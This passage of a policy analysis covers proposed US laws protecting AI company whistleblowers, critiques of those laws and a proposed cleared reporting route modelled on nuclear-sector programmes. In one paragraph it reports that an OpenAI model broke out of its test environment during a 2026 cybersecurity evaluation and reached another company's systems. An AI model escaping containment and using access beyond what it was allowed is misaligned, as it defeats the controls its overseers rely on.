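|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, unaddressed substantial and specific dangers | No procedure; the disclosure must be lawful | Introduced; in committee |
| Defence-bill amendment | Apparently the same | Apparently the same | Apparently the same | Offered in June 2026 |
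| Great American AI Act draft | The same | Breaches of federal law; possibly dangers to public health or safety | The disclosure must be lawful; limits on classified material by cross-reference | Discussion draft |
| SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authorities | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | A state cannot authorise the release of federal secrets | In force |

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" 13 months later, on 16 June. On 20 August Sayidali and colleagues described all three federal texts as proposals, and none is known to have become law by early December. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

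### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that staff can often see a danger before anyone outside the company. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of a company that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. The company may not have broken any law, so an employee who told the government might have no remedy if the company fired them.

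During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk and warned a government body beforehand.

In a letter supporting the bill, twenty-two groups similarly wrote that insiders' disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

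Bullock and Arnold add that the bill would place little burden on companies, since it requires no tests or licences and delays no products. This is mostly right, but a company that dismissed a poor performer soon after that employee made a report would have to prove its reasons to a demanding standard.

Companies worry mainly about trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill protects only reports made to officials or within the company, and probably doesn't protect reports of highly speculative harms. This addresses the concern that a disgruntled employee could safely hand secrets to a competitor, but it doesn't ensure that a congressional office will store a training method securely. In comments on California policy, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), they suggested a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, which the bill does not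 provide.

### Critics who want a stronger bill

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, offer the most detailed criticism of it in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", arguing that an employee would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, while the company could cite any cosmetic measure in its defence.

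This somewhat overstates the burden, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the words create a worse problem when an engineer discovers a danger on Monday and tells a supervisor on Tuesday, before the company has had a chance to address it. Read literally, the bill might not protect that first warning, although it is the one a responsible company should most want to hear. Deleting the words would solve this problem with little downside.

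Gitau and colleagues also identify people and losses that the bill may not cover:

- **Outside evaluators.** Staff at an independent testing organisation usually have no employment relationship with the developer, so the bill would not stop the developer from punishing them for a report. The critics would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.
- **Equity.** The bill doubles "back pay" without saying whether that includes shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement.
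- **Visas.** A foreign engineer who loses a job may also lose the right to stay in the country. The critics would offer temporary work authorisation, for up to two years at a time, to people who can credibly show that retaliation threatens their status.

Leaving equity out of the doubled award could cancel most of the benefit of doubling. An Anthropic engineer with the reported median total pay of about $557,000 earns roughly $240,000 to $312,000 of it in cash salary. Doubling only the cash gives $479,000 to $624,000, which is about what the engineer would have earned that year. If equity counted, the award would be about $1.1 million. Adding equity to the bill would therefore matter more than most of the proposed changes.

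The critics would also protect reports of breaches of state AI laws. They would ban contract terms that discourage reporting, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does, and presume retaliation when a company punishes a whistleblower within 90 days of a report. An employee who expected to be dismissed could exploit the presumption by reporting something first, but the company could rebut it with evidence that it had already planned the dismissal.

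Their most far-reaching proposal would protect staff who go public when official channels have failed or seem futile, or when a danger is imminent and serious. It would exclude classified information, but not export-controlled technology or details that attackers could use. An engineer who found an unclassified way to break widely used encryption might claim protection for publishing it before anyone had time to switch to another system. Congress could avoid this by protecting public warnings that a danger exists, but not publication of the method.

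## A cleared reporting route for AI company staff

No pending bill to protect AI whistleblowers specifies how an engineer could hand over a classified test result, and published proposals for AI reporting channels rarely cover classified material. The nuclear industry offers a better model. Employees of private companies that work on nuclear weapons can take classified evidence to an inspector general, the FBI or cleared congressional staff. Workers at commercial reactors can take safety concerns to a regulator with the expertise to check them. Congress could combine these arrangements for AI companies, but it would have to add deadlines and cover dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

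### What others have proposed

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, comes closest to proposing a cleared route. The paper considers what should happen if the US government took over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. It proposes a dissent channel for technical staff, meant to resolve safety concerns, not just record them. A surrogate could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. For emergencies, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

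The proposal assumes that the government runs the project, so the staff would probably be federal employees or contractors. Warnings about dangerous capabilities would go to the project's own leaders and auditors. A private company whose staff hold a few classified results would need a different reporting route.

Most other proposals are for a secure place to send ordinary company secrets. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal think tank, recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law create a hotline or government office for disclosures. It suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could receive them, if the bureau kept collecting the safety information that the Biden administration had required from frontier developers. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025. LawAI adds that companies might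 worry less about trade secrets if the law protected only disclosures made through this route. Bullock and Arnold, who suggested a similar office to California, thought handling reports properly might matter even more than preventing retaliation.

Other works fill in parts of the design:

- *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients, with secure and perhaps anonymous channels to reach them.
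- Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, describe a possible institute within the Commerce Department that would enforce security standards. It would use whistleblower reports to check compliance, alongside inspections and attempts to break into companies' systems.
- Ganz and Koch want the recipient to acknowledge each report and give substantive feedback by fixed dates. They cite European Union rules, which allow seven days for the first step and three months for the second.

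None of these works appears to explain how someone at a private AI company should deliver classified evidence, and more staff are likely to need that guidance. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, reported that an intelligence bill called for an AI security plan covering model weights, clearances and insider threats. The site expected demand for cleared AI workers to surge.

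### Who and what the present procedure leaves out

The U.S. Code lets any "individual", not only employees of the agencies or their contractors, give classified information to an intelligence agency's inspector general if the person follows the security rules. An engineer whose company voluntarily joined the NSA's classified test can therefore lawfully give an inspector general a benchmark score, so delivering classified information is not the main difficulty.

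But unless the voluntary agreement counts as an intelligence contract, the engineer cannot start the 21-day procedure for reaching Congress, and the inspector general may not have to act on the score. Staff at an independent evaluator helping with the test could have the same problem. The 2018 protection against reprisal also depends on a contract, so the engineer could follow every security rule and still have no federal remedy for being fired.

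Another gap is that an urgent concern must relate to a federal intelligence activity. If an engineer reported that a commercial model was dangerous and that NSA officials had ignored its test result, the inspector general might have to set aside the warning about the model and send Congress only the complaint about the NSA.

### Nuclear weapons contractors

The Energy Department relies on contractors to build and maintain nuclear weapons, so private employees hold some of the government's most dangerous secrets. In 1999 Congress gave these employees, and the department's own defence staff, a separate reporting route. Under the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, they may disclose classified information to:

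- members of the congressional committees with primary responsibility for overseeing the agency concerned
- staff of those committees who have a suitable clearance
- the Energy Department's inspector general
- the FBI
- any other part of the government that the Secretary of Energy designates.

The Department of Energy's *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures* (2001) sets out how to do it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures* still listed these rules in June 2026. Suppose a technician at a weapons plant finds that managers have falsified safety records:

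1. The technician gives the records to the department's inspector general. If the technician plans only to talk, a detailed description will do, though the inspector general may ask for it in writing.
2. A specialist office decides whether each document is classified, controlled or suitable for public release.
3. The inspector general finds out whether the intended recipient, such as a committee aide, has the right clearance.
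4. The inspector general explains the security requirements. The technician must use approved computers and copiers, for example, and send the records by secure means.
5. The technician makes the disclosure.

The technician does not have to convince the inspector general that the complaint is credible, and the Secretary of Energy does not receive it first. Both are improvements on the 1998 procedure. However, the rules set no deadline for the inspector general or for the security offices that advise on the documents, so the department could still cause a long delay.

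The rules also define a contractor broadly, to include any company, at any level of subcontracting, that has agreed with the federal government to perform under "a contract, license or other agreement". A similar definition in an AI law would very probably cover a company that joined the NSA's test voluntarily.

The list of reportable subjects is less useful for AI. The technician needs direct and specific evidence of a legal violation, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a false statement to Congress. A danger that breaks no law does not qualify by itself, so a copy of this list would not cover an engineer who thinks a commercial model is too dangerous to release.

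A technician who suffers reprisal can complain to the Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals, which must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous. The Secretary can order the contractor to remedy the reprisal and can sue a contractor that refuses. The programme does not let the technician sue, although the department lists several other protections for contractor staff, including section 5851 of Title 42, the nuclear industry's main whistleblower law. The U.S. Code requires an annual report on reprisal investigations, but only to the two Armed Services Committees. Without published results, it is hard to know how well the programme protects people.

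### Commercial nuclear workers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactors and other users of radioactive material, provides more evidence of how a reporting route performs. Some of the companies it oversees hold classified information, and its *Reports* rule requires those with security-cleared facilities to tell the agency about suspected violations of the laws protecting that information.

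Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), any NRC employee may receive a concern, however minor. A review board then decides whether to order an inspection, a technical review or an investigation. If the concern involves classified information or plant security details, staff arrange a secure setting and remind the worker how to transmit the information. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, the agency aims to finish simpler cases within six months.

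Workers use this route, and inspectors often confirm their concerns. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 the year before. Over five years, inspectors substantiated an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about nuclear materials. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, they confirmed that the operations department had a "chilled" environment, in which people felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. Not every allegation comes from a whistleblower, since companies reported 48% of the suspected wilful violations in 2024.

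The record on reprisal, which the NRC calls discrimination, is much less encouraging. By 30 April 2025 the agency had not substantiated any discrimination concern raised in 2024, though it had closed only 26% of those that passed its initial screening. In 83% of the closed cases, the worker had withdrawn the claim. Some of these workers may have settled privately and others may have given up, but the figures do not separate the two groups.

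If the NRC confirms reprisal, it can punish the employer but cannot restore the worker's job or award back pay. To seek those remedies, the worker must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably allow 90. NRC staff also help Labor Department investigators get any clearances they need. The AI bills don't provide for this help, although an engineer's claim may depend on classified evidence.

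The NRC licenses nuclear plants, so a company has to take its findings seriously. An AI office could not easily copy this advantage, because the government's testing of frontier models is formally voluntary. Ganz and Koch think that an agency's power to act is as important as protecting the people who report to it. Without that power, an AI reporting office could confirm a danger and have no way to stop it.

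### Choosing the recipients

A revised route could combine the Energy Department's access to cleared recipients with the NRC's low threshold and technical reviews. It should cover anyone who holds classified or export-controlled information through work on frontier AI, whatever agreement their employer has with the government. They could report any substantial and specific danger, including one from a commercial model.

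Three existing offices could plausibly receive the reports. The ICIG can already handle NSA material, but works under the DNI, who also leads the administration's work on superintelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security understands controlled technology, but it also enforces the export rules, so it could fine an engineer who admitted to mishandling a file. The Commerce Department's inspector general is independent of the DNI and does not run the export controls, but would probably need more cleared staff and secure rooms. Congress should let staff choose between the two inspectors general, as NSA employees can already choose among three offices. This would cost more than a single office, but an engineer who distrusted one inspector general could report to the other.

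Either office would need help to judge a technical warning. Many of the best AI specialists work for the companies, and an expert on loan from a rival would learn a competitor's secrets. A small permanent team shared by the two offices would avoid this conflict, although government salaries would make recruitment hard. Anyone who helped run a disputed test should not review it.

The intelligence committees are the obvious recipients in Congress because their staff can handle the material. But they have little authority over commercial AI, and other committees already receive some classified information about it. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, the two companies gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in April 2026. Sending every report to several committees would make it more likely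 that someone acted, but would also increase the risk of a leak. A reasonable compromise is to give the full report to both intelligence committees and an unclassified notice to the committees that oversee homeland security and commerce, which could then request access to the full report for particular members and staff.

### Lawyers and foreign staff

An engineer needs legal advice before handing over a classified document, but getting a lawyer cleared could take too long to prevent the harm. The inspectors general could keep a list of lawyers who already have clearances and give the one the engineer chooses access within a few days. Lawyers who depend on the government for their clearances might be reluctant to confront it, so the inspectors general should not be able to remove lawyers from the list for representing a client vigorously.

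The lawyer could also act as the surrogate that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, which would keep the engineer's name out of the first report. This would not guarantee anonymity, because if only six people at a company have seen a benchmark score, managers may quickly guess who reported it.

Foreign staff usually cannot get a clearance, but they may know a great deal about a dangerous model. The 2024 amendments let people without a clearance take a classified result to an intelligence inspector general. Congress would need to extend that protection to reports made to the Commerce Department's inspector general.

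The route need not reveal secrets to a foreign government, because the inspector general only has to receive information from the engineer and can keep any reply unclassified. The risk to the engineer's visa is a bigger problem. Ganz and Koch would grant temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe that the reported conduct occurred. The test should also cover people who reasonably believed there was a danger, or it would exclude those whose warnings turned out to be mistaken.

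### Deadlines, conflicts and clearances

The inspector general, not the agency head, should deliver the report to Congress. The agency head would have seven days to comment and to propose security conditions, after which standard conditions would apply. This rule would prevent a DNI from causing a delay like the 241 days in the Gabbard case by failing to reply.

The executive branch would probably object that the President controls national security information, as the Justice Department argued in 1996. An agency head may also know of a risk that the inspector general does not, such as the risk that a report could expose a spy. The seven days would let the agency tell the committees about the risk and ask them to limit who reads the report. Congress has accepted a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons contractors, whose staff can go to cleared committee aides without the Secretary of Energy's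 permission. It kept that arrangement when it moved the programme to a new part of the U.S. Code in December 2025.

Some reports are too urgent for a 21-day wait. If a company planned to release a model the next morning, the inspector general should be able to alert the committees, and any agency with power to intervene, within hours. NRC staff must similarly respond at once to an allegation that raises an overriding safety issue. Because people might call every concern an emergency, the inspector general should decide which reports are urgent enough for this faster route.

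An official accused in a report should be allowed to comment on it but should have no other part in handling it. The inspector general should decide whether an official has a conflict of interest, because the general statute now leaves that decision to the agency head, even when the conflict is the agency head's own. A report accusing one inspector general should go to the other. An engineer could name an official just to keep the report away from that person, but this would only send it to someone else.

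Clearances are harder to protect because *Egan* keeps courts from judging whether an agency was right to revoke one. Congress could let the agency suspend a whistleblower's access immediately but require a panel from other agencies to review the decision within 60 days. The panel's ruling would have to be binding, unlike the recommendations intelligence staff can get now. The agency would object that outsiders might force it to trust someone it considers dangerous. A weaker version would let the agency deny the person access to classified information but require the employer to offer unclassified work at the same pay. This would suit AI companies better than intelligence agencies because engineers can do much of an AI company's work without a clearance.

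### One report under both sets of rules

Suppose an AI company with no federal contract joins the NSA's classified test under a voluntary agreement. The test measures the model's cyber capabilities with a fixed amount of computing power, and the model scores below the secret threshold. On 1 March 2027, an engineer discovers that the model scores far above the threshold with ten times as much computing power, an amount customers will be able to buy. The company has followed the test rules and broken no law. It plans to release the model on 15 April.

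| Date in 2027 | Under current law | Under the revised route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The engineer tells managers, who reply that the company followed the rules. | The same. |
| 3 March | An uncleared lawyer can give only general advice. | The engineer gives an inspector general an unclassified outline and chooses a cleared lawyer. |
| 8 March | The engineer delivers the score to the ICIG securely. No deadline starts. | The engineer and the lawyer deliver the score. The 21 days start, and the committees learn that a report exists. |
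| 22 March | Nobody has to act. | The inspector general finds that the report appears credible and asks the NSA's director for comments. |
| 29 March | Nobody has to tell Congress. | The inspector general gives the intelligence committees the report, with or without comments. |
| 15 April | The company releases the model. | The committees have had 17 days to question the engineer, the company and the NSA. |
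| 22 April | The company dismisses the engineer, who may have no federal claim. | The engineer can complain to a cleared Labor Department investigator and later go to court. |
| 8 September | Nobody owes the engineer an answer. | The inspector general must report the outcome to the engineer, as far as secrecy allows. |

Under current law the engineer could warn a congressional office in general terms, but the office would have little to act on without the score. California's law might protect the engineer if the danger were catastrophic and the engineer's job involved assessing such risks.

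An intelligence contract would only partly improve the engineer's position. The complaint that the NSA had designed a poor test could then reach Congress by 29 March, if the inspector general considered it an urgent concern and every official met the deadlines. If it were held up from 8 March for 241 days, as long as the Gabbard complaint was, Congress would not see it until 4 November, more than six months after the release.

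Under the revised route, the model could still come out on 15 April if the government did nothing. The committees could press the NSA to repeat the test with more computing power, and the Commerce Department could try to require an export licence, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The company might also delay the release voluntarily once it knew officials had seen the result.

### Buried warnings, over-classification and leaks

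Warnings sent through a cleared route could be ignored. The people who read a report cannot discuss its contents publicly, and the engineer who wrote it cannot correct them if they misrepresent it. A company might also tell worried staff to use the official route and then treat the matter as closed. Even if deadlines make officials deliver a warning to Congress, Congress may not take it seriously.

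For this reason, Congress should not make the cleared route the only one the law protects, a possibility LawAI raises. An engineer with an unclassified memo should remain free to take it to a regulator or any member of Congress. Publishing figures on reports would also help. The NRC updates its counts every month, including how many allegations are open and how many it has substantiated. But there are so few frontier AI companies that figures for each one could reveal who had complained, so totals for the whole industry would be safer. These would not let the public judge a particular warning, but they would show whether the office was leaving most of its reports unanswered.

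The route might also encourage officials to classify too much. An official who receives an embarrassing company memo could mark the government's copy Secret, and the engineer might then be afraid to mention the original. The classification review in the Department of Energy rules could make this worse, because cautious reviewers may prefer to restrict a document. It could also help the engineer by officially confirming that a document is safe to share. A revised law should state that sending private information to an inspector general does not make the company's own copy classified. It should also give reviewers a deadline and let the engineer appeal to someone outside the agency that made the decision.

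Leaks are the most serious security objection. Over time, two offices would collect descriptions of how to defeat the safeguards of several frontier models, and foreign spies would have good reason to target them. Approved computers and secure storage reduce the risk but do not remove it. The offices could hold less material by examining sensitive logs at the company, but an inspector's visit might reveal who had complained. The offices should therefore take only the evidence needed to judge the warning, and never the model's weights.

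Refusing to create a cleared route also carries security risks. An engineer with no lawful way to deliver a warning may give a reporter far more information than an inspector general would have needed. No one can say how often a cleared route would prevent this, since some people will distrust any government office. But company staff would already have the information, and disclosing it in an inspector general's secure room is safer than sending it to a newspaper.
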